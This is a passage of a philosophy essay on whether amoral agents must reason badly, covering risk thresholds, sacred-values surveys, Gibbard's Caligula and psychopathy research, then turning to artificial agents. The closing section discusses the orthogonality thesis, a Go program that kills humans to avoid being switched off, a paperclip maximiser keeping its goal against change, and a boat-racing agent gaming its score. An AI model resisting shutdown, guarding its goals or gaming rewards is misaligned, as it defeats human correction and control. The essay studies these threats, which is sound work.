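The filter produces strange results for plans, though its results in the table look sensible enough. Suppose a woman must choose between two contracts before she tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the first contract brings her $1 million and an 8 percent risk of a violation, while the second brings no money and no risk. If it lands tails, the first pays nothing and the second pays a dollar. If the coin lands heads, she ought to prefer the second contract, because 8 percent is over her threshold. If it lands tails, she ought to prefer it too, because a dollar is better than nothing. Yet before the toss the first contract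 carries only a 4 percent risk, which passes the filter, and it is worth far more money, so she signs it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which requires her to choose an option if she ought to choose it whichever way the coin lands.

### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a related objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. You believe that you should kill someone who is trying to murder the ten, but must never kill someone who is endangering them by accident. You can't tell whether either skier means to kill.

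Suppose your threshold is 5 percent and each skier independently has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. Taken separately, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 percent, so you may not shoot both. You could reply that each shot should be assessed separately. But if you could kill both skiers with one bullet, that would be a single act with a 7.8 percent risk, which is over your threshold. It is hard to believe that you may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

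Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier faces more than a 4 percent chance of being killed while innocent, so you may shoot both, no matter how many bullets you use. This fits the idea of respect rather well, since what you owe one skier doesn't depend on how many others there are.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the problem comes back. A series of acts may each carry a small risk of wronging the *same* person. A rule that applies the threshold to each person separately also permits exposing many people to risks just under the threshold while forbidding exposing a single person to a risk just over it. With a threshold of 5 percent, you could impose a 4 percent risk of death on each of a hundred innocent people, which would probably kill about four of them, but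 you could not impose a 6 percent risk on one.

Huemer thinks anyone who gives a consideration absolute priority has three options, all bad. If any risk counts, almost everything is forbidden. If only certainty counts, the prohibition never applies, because nothing is certain. If only risks above some threshold count, two acts can each be right whether or not you do the other, yet be wrong together. He applies this to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts can't require absolute certainty of guilt, because they would then convict nobody, but any working court system is virtually certain to punish some innocent people.

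Huemer shows that the difficulty also arises outside morality, for people who think that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of ordinary comfort. In his example, two painters each need $10,000, and each has slightly too small a chance of producing a masterpiece to justify taking the money from the poor. Each gift is a mistake when judged separately, but making both is right because together they raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold.

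Absolutists have tried to avoid this problem by limiting the prohibition to *intentional* harm, since people usually know what they intend. Huemer answers that people can't be certain of their intentions if unconscious intentions are possible. The restriction also wouldn't help in the skier case, because you certainly intend to shoot the man and are unsure only whether he is innocent.

A defender of thresholds might instead keep a running total of risk. Shooting the first skier would then use up most of what is permitted, and you might have to leave the second alone. But then ten people would die because their skier happened to come second, and a careful driver would eventually have to give up driving, however safe she still was. That seems no better than the original problem.

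Another response is that imposing a risk on someone can itself wrong them. Suppose a man drives recklessly past a child and, by luck, doesn't hit her. Many people would say that he has already wronged her, and that the result isn't morally the same as if he had passed at a safe speed. The wrong here consists in what might have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that expected utility theory struggles with this because, in the theory, an outcome's utility doesn't depend on how probable the outcome was or on what else might have happened. We could include the danger in the outcome, as Maurice did with his alternatives, but then the outcomes whose probabilities we are weighing would themselves contain probabilities.

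The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests asking whether exposing a person to a risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This test explains why people may drive past one another's houses, since nearly everyone gains from roads. It also clearly rules out the solvent if the families bear the risk and the factory takes the profit. But the test replaces the question of how much risk is too much with the question of what people can justify to one another, which the axioms don't address.

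### Offering money for what isn't for sale

All of this assumes that some people really refuse to trade certain values. A sceptic could say they are only bargaining. In laboratory experiments, mostly with American students and unrealistic scenarios, participants were outraged when researchers asked them to trade a sacred value for money, but gave way fairly easily afterwards. Some psychologists concluded that the values were "pseudosacred".

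Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, and some also said that their people must never make such a compromise, however great the benefit. These moral absolutists, as the researchers called them, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

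The researchers then randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise. For instance, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, or Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year for Israel from the United States for a hundred years, or $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years. The third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. For example, Palestinians would renounce their right of return, or Israel would declare that it gave up its sacred right to the West Bank.

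The material benefit reduced opposition among participants who merely had strong preferences, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violent resistance among the absolutists. The symbolic concession cut the odds that absolutist settlers would intensely support violence by three-quarters, and it roughly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. It had these effects without making participants any more confident that the deal would succeed.

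The random assignment makes it fairly clear that the offers caused the difference within each group. It doesn't show that holding a value sacred caused people's reactions, since the absolutists weren't randomly assigned to be absolutists and may have differed from the others in many ways. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, and their evidence that symbolic concessions reduced settlers' support for violence was borderline on one measure (*p* = 0.06). Finally, the participants reported their feelings about imaginary deals rather than deciding whether to reject real ones.

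Ginges and colleagues write that, from a rational perspective, the added benefit should have lowered opposition. That follows only if the money leaves the rest of the outcome unchanged. A settler may think that giving up land for peace is a tragedy and that selling it is a disgrace. If so, he is comparing two different outcomes and may be consistent. But none of the simple models of respect predicts his reaction. If respect is modeled as a penalty or an absolute priority, a violation plus a billion dollars is still better than a violation alone. If it is modeled as a filter, the filter discards both deals without ranking them. To represent him, we have to add that accepting payment is itself a failure to respect the land, much as Kant thought it a mistake to put a price on what has dignity.

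The symbolic concessions also count against reading "sacred" as "infinitely valuable", because the absolutists softened when the other side gave up something sacred too. In interviews that Ginges and colleagues quote, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, similarly wanted an apology for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return, and Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

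Later work extends the finding to more places. In a summary published by Library of Social Science (2016), Scott Atran lists studies with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Israelis and Palestinians. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* also draws on interviews with leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, held to compare their responses with those of their publics. A more recent review, *What Sustains Wars*, warns that programmes for buying off committed extremists "could well backfire", but accepts that people also do a good deal of ordinary calculation when they compete for power and resources. Atran contributed to most of this research, so it is not independent replication. The evidence for the effect would be stronger if groups without a stake in the theory had found it too.

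## Whether a person without moral concern must reason badly

The settlers and refugees in these surveys had values they refused to sell. People with no moral values are a harder test for the content claim. If a rational agent must hold certain moral values, whatever else she wants, then anyone indifferent to morality has a defect of reason. Instrumentalists think such a person may have a defect of reason, like anyone else, but need not. A single amoral person who reasoned perfectly would therefore refute the content claim, if the two sides could agree on what perfect reasoning is. Instrumentalism is compatible with any number of amoral people who reason badly.

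Philosophers have looked for the perfect reasoner in thought experiments and in prisons.

### The coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula makes no error of fact or logic. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and he enjoys their suffering.

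In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) follows Moore in holding that two people can agree on every fact of empirical science and still disagree about morality. The one who is wrong needn't be ignorant, illogical or confused about concepts. Gibbard explains this by treating judgments about what one ought to do as something like plans. To think an act morally wrong, roughly, is to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. We can therefore condemn Caligula without finding a mistake in his reasoning. Gibbard leaves open whether someone who thinks an act wrong always plans, all things considered, not to do it. So calling Caligula's conduct wrong may not settle whether he has most reason to stop.

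The philosopher Sharon Street says outright that Caligula may have most reason to continue torturing people for fun. According to Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, she thinks a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. All of Caligula's other judgments support torture, so on this view his reasons to torture are conclusive. Street has also defended Parfit's man who ignores pain on Tuesdays. She doesn't think her view makes ordinary people's reasons precarious. Their reasons are similar because they share a human nature, though she thinks reason alone doesn't guarantee this similarity.

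A Kantian will deny that Caligula could be coherent. Korsgaard holds, on the basis of what Walden calls "practical reason as such", that some moral judgments are true from every point of view an agent could have. If she is right, Caligula contradicts himself somewhere, even if he never notices. Describing him as coherent doesn't show that he could be. A novelist can describe a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, but Euclid proved that there isn't one. The Kantian argument, by contrast, has a gap at the step from valuing one's own humanity to respecting everybody's, and Caligula can stop there as easily as the miser can.

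Someone who thinks that reasons come from what is valuable can admit that Caligula is coherent and still say that he fails to recognize a reason to stop, namely his victims' agony. Street's Darwinian dilemma is also an argument against this view. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with independent truths about reasons, people's judgments could be mostly right only by an extraordinary coincidence. If people instead evolved to detect such truths, that is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a simpler one. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling matched any independent truth. So a critic who says that Caligula fails to recognize a reason has to explain how she came to recognize it herself.

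The Darwinian argument is a serious challenge, but Guardo points out that it relies on standards for belief, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and accepting what one's other beliefs make very likely. Street holds that reasons for belief, like reasons for action, depend on a person's own starting point. Guardo therefore imagines Shannon, who usually accepts what her other beliefs make very likely, but not if the conclusion would make her severely depressed, as the thought that most of our values are mistaken would. From her standpoint the Darwinian argument fails, and Street has no neutral ground for calling her mistaken. Guardo accepts this, and says that Street needs to persuade only her actual opponents, who do hold ordinary standards of evidence. But a reader who thinks Shannon is unreasonable, however coherent her outlook, already uses "unreasonable" in a sense that could apply to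 Caligula.

Most people immediately think that something must be wrong with Caligula. Everyone in this dispute agrees, because he is monstrously cruel, so the reaction doesn't show that his *reasoning* is at fault. Gibbard discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly reach moral conclusions through quick emotional reactions and then construct a justification, as a lawyer does for a client. If Haidt is right, horror at torture could easily lead people to call Caligula "irrational" as well as "sick" and "evil". Caligula as described is also hard to imagine. Cruel people in real life are often reckless or self-deceived, so we may be reacting to faults that the example excludes.

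The opposite intuition is no better. Someone who uses "rational" to mean "coherent" will find it obvious that Caligula is rational, but her intuition is evidence only of how she uses the word.

### Nichols's argument from psychopaths

Philosophers became interested in psychopathy partly because they can't simply stipulate that a real person is coherent. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly describes it as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions, little empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Clinicians usually diagnose it with the revised Psychopathy Checklist, which covers twenty characteristics such as callousness, superficial charm and impulsivity. They score each from 0 to 2, and a total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis. The average person scores about 4, and psychopaths make up less than one percent of the population.

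Wonderly says psychopaths aren't especially sadistic, so they are more like the miser than like Caligula. But they seem to miss something. One rapist, puzzled by his victim's terror, remarked, "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant".

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that such people threaten moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. His argument, as Wonderly reports it, goes roughly like this:

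1. Psychopaths have an impaired capacity for moral judgment.
2. They seem competent reasoners, whereas very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities, who reason less well, don't have this impairment.
3. So a defect of reasoning doesn't explain the impairment.
4. Psychopaths do have a marked emotional deficit, which would explain it.
5. So the capacity for moral judgment depends on emotion in a way that rationalists wouldn't lead us to expect.

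The evidence for the first step comes from a test that psychologists originally designed for children, which Neil Levy describes in *Psychopaths and blame*. Children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They treat only the rule against talking as a convention that depends on authority.

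*Norms with feeling* (Nichols, 2002) argues that distinguishing moral from conventional rules requires both a body of information about which acts people prohibit and an emotional mechanism that responds to some of those acts. If so, a rule of etiquette should seem less conventional when breaking it is disgusting. Nichols found that people do distinguish spitting at the table from ordinary breaches of convention, and along the same dimensions as moral violations. This is good evidence that feelings affect how people classify rules. It also makes the ability to draw the distinction a less suitable measure of moral understanding, because someone can regard a rule as independent of authority without thinking it has anything to do with morality.

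Even if psychopaths were perfectly rational, rationalists could keep part of their view. They claim that people use "moral requirement" to mean a requirement of reason (the conceptual claim) and that such requirements exist (the substantive claim). According to Zarpentine, rational amoralists would threaten the substantive claim. Someone who gave up that claim but kept the conceptual one would have to conclude that nothing is morally required of anybody. Zarpentine would sooner consider giving up rationalism altogether to preserve morality.

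### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes how, in 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the children's test to psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. They had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. Philosophers have reported this result differently. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, cites Blair's conclusion that psychopaths regard moral rules as merely conventional. Levy reports that the patients in Blair's small sample made the opposite error in their answers, tending to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it.

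The two reports are compatible if the patients were hiding what they thought. Someone who sees every rule as an arbitrary convention, and who hopes for release from a secure hospital, has good reason to condemn every act. But if the patients were trying to make a good impression, their answers are weak evidence of what they understood. Researchers can reduce this incentive by telling participants in advance how many of the acts are moral violations, so that condemning all of them no longer helps.

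Other researchers have used dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, several studies with standard dilemmas failed to find that psychopathy impairs judgments about harming victims. The paper attributes this to the dilemmas, which test abstract principles that a person can apply without feeling anything. It separated judgments about physical harm from judgments about emotional distress in samples from the general community, and found that psychopathy did make a difference. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers another reason for the conflicting results. In that study, the checklist's four facets of psychopathy were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which a total score could easily hide.

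A person may also know what society condemns without condemning it herself. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a US online study that tried to separate the two by asking some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy simply misunderstood social standards, their answers should have differed from other people's by the same amount in both conditions. The results suggested that they differ from others both in what they think society condemns and in their own standards.

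Pooling the evidence hasn't resolved the doubts about the first step of Nichols's argument. Critics of the idea that psychopaths are morally blind cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld as showing little sign of any fundamental problem with psychopaths' moral judgment.

Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, thinks explicit answers are the wrong thing to measure, since psychopaths are manipulative and may say what others want to hear. He and his colleagues gave prisoners a priming task, which measures how seeing one word affects a person's response to what comes next. Words such as "murder" automatically prompted negative responses among prisoners low in psychopathy. This effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. The responses took less than a second, so they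 would be hard to fake.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. The contrast with non-moral words suggests that something specific is missing. But a person can lack a quick negative association with something and still understand why it is bad. A surgeon, for example, may have stopped flinching at the word "blood" and still know why losing too much of it is dangerous.

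### Maibom's reply and the forgotten wallet

Rationalists have mostly disputed the second step, that psychopaths reason competently. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain psychopaths' immorality as well as anyone else. As Wonderly summarises her case, psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their abilities, and have trouble changing their behaviour when it goes badly. These faults make it harder for them to take the means to their ends and to foresee the results of what they do. Maibom thinks the same faults also make it harder for them to ask, as Kant recommends, whether everyone could act as they propose to.

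Experiments on learning support part of this. In a typical reversal experiment, a participant learns which response earns a reward, and then the experimenter changes which response is rewarded. Blair, Joseph Newman and others have found that psychopaths are slower than other people to abandon a response that no longer earns a reward. They learn normally from punishment in simple tasks, and images of pointed guns or attacking snakes frighten them as they would anyone. But when they are pursuing a goal, punishment does less to make them change course. Some psychologists attribute this to unusually narrow attention, which leaves psychopaths with little awareness of anything but the goal.

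The psychologist Robert Hare described a man who stopped for beer on his way to a party and realised that he had forgotten his wallet. To save himself the walk home, he robbed a gas station with a piece of wood, badly injuring the attendant. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett uses the case to argue that psychopaths are rational only in the short term. In her view, they adopt means disproportionate to their ends, and a psychopath may plan to become a professional athlete and, later the same day, a doctor, without training for either.

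The man with the wallet seems to reason badly, at least if he wants to stay out of prison. But an instrumentalist would agree, because the man is risking something he wants a great deal for something he wants a little. If all psychopaths are like him, Nichols hasn't found his rational amoralists, but rationalists haven't found support for the content claim either. If a drug cured this man of his impulsiveness and changed nothing else, he would walk home for his wallet. Nothing about his improved planning suggests that he would begin to care about the attendant, and under the content claim his fault is that he doesn't care.

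### When emotion is part of reason

Kennett has a further reply that addresses the psychopath's lack of concern. Kant thought that people need a kind of moral feeling to be receptive to reason's demands. A psychopath may lack reverence for reason, or may not mind being inconsistent. If so, his emotional deficit is itself a deficit in his response to reasons. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, concludes that rationalism is perfectly compatible with the evidence. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, draws on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio and also thinks rationalists would do better to argue that emotions help people respond to rational norms than to blame psychopaths' behaviour mainly on faulty reasoning.

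Some feelings plausibly help people reason. A person who never felt afraid would learn slowly from her mistakes. But fear would help her whatever her goals were, including immoral ones. To answer Nichols, rationalists need to show that reasoning well also takes concern for other people, and that is the point in dispute. If they count concern for others as part of reason, then evidence that psychopaths lack it could never count against their view. Zavaliy (2012) presents this dilemma in *On Rational Amoralists*, arguing that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic.

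He may be too quick to call the charge empirically false, given the experiments on reversal. But those experiments don't show that the people who learn badly are the same people who feel little for others. On a twenty-item checklist with a threshold of 30, someone can score 0 on five items and still receive the diagnosis, so two psychopaths could differ completely on ten items. One might be cold and careful while the other is warm and reckless. Many researchers now distinguish primary psychopaths, who have little anxiety and shallow emotions, from secondary psychopaths, who are anxious and impulsive and may have fairly normal emotional responses. Nichols needs the primary kind for his argument, but the wallet story sounds more like a case of the secondary kind.

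Even the emotional deficit may be more a lack of interest than an incapacity. When Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopaths a hand being slapped and told them to empathize, brain areas associated with empathy responded normally. Jean Decety and colleagues measured electrical activity in the brain and found that psychopaths noticed other people's pain as quickly as anyone but didn't keep attending to it. Brain activity is an uncertain guide to what someone feels. But if this reading is right, some psychopaths can take in another person's suffering but usually aren't interested enough to do so. That makes them closer to the rational amoralist of philosophy than people who can't.

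### What the evidence could settle

In *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths criticise how philosophers use research on psychopaths. Many philosophers cite the data as evidence that psychopaths have significant impairments in the precursors of moral reasoning, and argue that psychopaths therefore aren't responsible for what they do. Jalava and Griffiths reviewed the studies and concluded that this view of the data is mistaken. They address the debate about responsibility, but Nichols and his critics rely on much the same research. The conflicting reports of Blair's experiment are a fair example of how authors can repeat the result of a small study until it is treated as a fact about psychopaths.

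Better data would still leave open the question of what causes what. Kennett and her co-author Steve Matthews point out that children begin to reflect on their desires and control themselves at about the same age as they begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions. But two changes can happen at the same age without one causing the other, as when children lose their first milk teeth and learn to read. If people with poor self-control often lack moral concern, the poor self-control may be the cause. But narrow attention might cause both, or someone who never cared what others thought of him might have missed the training in self-control that other children get from trying to please people.

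Rationalists could claim support from an experiment in which a treatment widened psychopaths' attention and improved their planning, and the psychopaths then began to care about people who could do nothing for them. The support would be stronger if the treatment had done nothing directly to their emotions. But Maibom and Kennett could no longer explain amorality by a general impairment of practical reason if researchers found people who had never cared about anyone else, but who planned years ahead, judged their own abilities accurately and changed course promptly when the payoffs changed.

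A Kantian could accept that some people lack moral concern and still plan well. She claims that these people violate a principle to which they are committed, and a person can overlook a contradiction in his commitments while doing well on every test psychologists have devised. To show that there is a contradiction, she needs an argument that works for every possible agent. A fact about one percent of human beings, or even all of them, would not be enough, because it might only reflect how human brains happen to develop.

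Whether an amoral person is irrational also depends on how he fails to respond to moral reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, warns that it is ambiguous to call psychopaths insensitive to moral reasons. A psychopath might be unable to recognise that his victim's pain counts against hurting her, or he might recognise this and be unmoved. If he himself judges that he has compelling reason to stop, and doesn't intend to, he is irrational even in Scanlon's narrow sense, and instrumentalists can agree that his attitudes conflict. If he knows only that *other people* regard her pain as a reason, his attitudes don't conflict. Psychologists can try to find out which description fits a given prisoner by asking what he personally finds acceptable as well as what society does.

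In reply to a reader, Sinnott-Armstrong writes that even a psychopath has some reason not to cause intense pain, though he may deny this or give the reason too little weight. This is a claim about how much the victim's pain matters, and testing the psychopath could not confirm or refute it.

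## What follows for artificial agents

Engineers might one day build a rational amoralist, which philosophers have looked for among imprisoned psychopaths. A psychopath has a human brain, so his lack of concern for others may come with impulsiveness or narrow attention. A machine might have no ultimate concern for anyone and still plan years ahead and correct its mistakes promptly.

### Clever without being fully rational

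*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives this possibility its standard formulation, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and producing as many paperclips as possible. An agent with the paperclip goal is like the miser, except that it pursues paperclips instead of money.

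"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't imply that they are equally likely, or that anyone knows how to build a machine with a goal of their choosing.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. He takes no position on whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and be moved by, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full rationality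 requires.

A Kantian can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still deny that the paperclip maximiser is fully rational. Korsgaard's claim that the means-end principle can't stand alone is about what a reasoner is committed to, and an agent can be very effective while violating its commitments. A value-based theorist can also accept the thesis and say that the machine fails to respond to strong reasons. So the thesis doesn't refute the content claim, though the machine would be just as dangerous if that claim were true.

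The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can never motivate anyone without a desire, though that view would make it easy to defend. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire for paperclips could override them, or a very intelligent system might never form such beliefs.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible machines. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* replies that much of Armstrong's paper argues against a needlessly strong claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Someone could agree that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still think that nobody is likely to build one. *Will artificial agents pursue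 power by default?* (2025) makes the more modest claim that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning doesn't *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. Designers need to worry even if only this version is true.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on biological grounds that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they treat intelligence and values as completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that an animal's mind is a general planner with a separate goal added. But the values that shape an animal's intelligence need not benefit others, just as a hawk's values don't benefit the mouse it hunts. Machines also don't have to acquire their abilities the way animals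 did.

### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different criticism in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept Bostrom's definition but question whether it suits the way people use the thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes everything humans can do, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid.

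Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. In the usual story about a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go, the program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a program that could work this out would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

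This is a fair question for anyone who thinks the program would be unable to reflect on its goal, but Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that it could. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to accept it. More intelligence makes a person less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, the program can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If it judges "bad" by the number of games won, it will reject the claim, because killing everyone doesn't change that number when other things are equal.

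The paperclip maximiser also judges a change of goal only by how many paperclips would result. If something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be better, it keeps its current goal, because switching would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips than refusing.

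The program acts on the thoughts that serve its goal and not on the others, so the place where its realisations stop isn't arbitrary, contrary to what Müller and Cannon suspect. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes much the same distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring what it ought to do.

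Moral internalists deny that understanding and motivation can be separated like this. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation or reason to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 percent towards the opposite view. If realism and internalism are both true, and a superintelligence could discover the moral truth, it seems it would have to be motivated to act well.

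Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics can argue brilliantly about right and wrong and be unmoved by any of it, but they deny that she is sincerely making moral judgments. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is not comforting.

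These replies seem good to me, but they assume that only an agent's existing goals can move it. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. He takes a stable goal of making paperclips as a premise, but such a goal is impossible if objective morality exists and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover it and be compelled to follow it. He calls this combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. Williams's argument about the man who mistreats his wife needed a similar assumption.

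For machines, designers may be able to *make* the assumption true. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. Dung points out that engineers can train such systems to pursue more or less any reward, however silly. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Its skill at scoring did not improve its goal. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, very capable systems might have a narrower range of goals than Bostrom supposes, though showing that the remaining goals are good would take a further argument.

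### Petersen's argument from unclear goals

Even the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open what counts as a paperclip. It doesn't specify whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that designers can't settle all such questions in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is. He thinks ethics could enter through that learning process.

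It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If a machine revises its goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed some standard, and that standard seems to have been the machine's real goal all along. If it has no reason, it has changed without learning anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the machine can aim for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals, and that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want. His example is Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money and is better for it.

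The rest of the argument can be set out in steps:

1. Any fairly complex final goal is underspecified, so a machine must learn it.
2. The best way to learn it is to look for coherence among beliefs and goals.
3. Coherence requires the machine to be consistent with the goals of its future selves.
4. Software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
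5. There is also no sharp line between the machine and its predecessors, who include its human designers. So it must take their purposes into account, and by the same reasoning those of other people.
6. Looking for coherence among everyone's goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Petersen gives superintelligences about a 30 percent chance of being automatically ethical. He finds the individual claims in his argument plausible, but their conjunction much less so. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of the six steps had an 82 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, all six together would have about a 30 percent chance of being true.

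The first two steps are the strongest. A machine that asks why people wanted paperclips will probably make some that people can use. The fifth step is much weaker. Someone can study another person's purposes without adopting them, as a lawyer does when she looks for a loophole in a statute. Noon also differs from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night. In the same way, the machine might regard its next version as itself and a stranger in another country as somebody else.

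A machine can also reach coherence by leaving out some people's goals. People's goals conflict, so no coherent goal can include them all, and the machine could exclude those of the families downstream as easily as those of the factory's owners. To rule this out, Petersen needs a reason for the machine to consider everyone's goals impartially. The Kantians needed the same kind of reason to get from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours. Petersen calls their argument highly controversial and cites the coherent Caligula against it.

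Petersen also concedes that the argument doesn't apply to simple goals. If a company could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and if maximising the number of such paperclips were enough to produce a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### What the four claims offer a designer

If every sufficiently capable reasoner would discover moral values and act on them, designers could concentrate on capability and would not need to build in morality separately. But they might not like what such a reasoner did. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that only pleasure matters morally. A superintelligence that knew this would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very inefficient by that standard. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost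 the whole accessible universe is devoted to pleasure and people keep the Milky Way.

The modest claims give designers little help. The paperclip maximiser satisfies the presupposition claim because it has a final goal. It can also satisfy the coherence claim, and being coherent makes it more dangerous.

The policy claim is more useful, at least for machines that need partners. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a new final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody will deal with it otherwise. Danielson's tournament programs, which could read one another, were a simple model of this. But the agents people worry about are powerful enough to take what they want, so they have no such reason to keep their word.

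If the content claim is false or unproven, designers have to put moral values in deliberately. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first work out how to give a machine values and decide later which values. He thinks the methods engineers use may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits theories on which people should produce as much good as possible. It is less clear how to use it to build a machine that respects rights.

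### Goals, constraints and learned values

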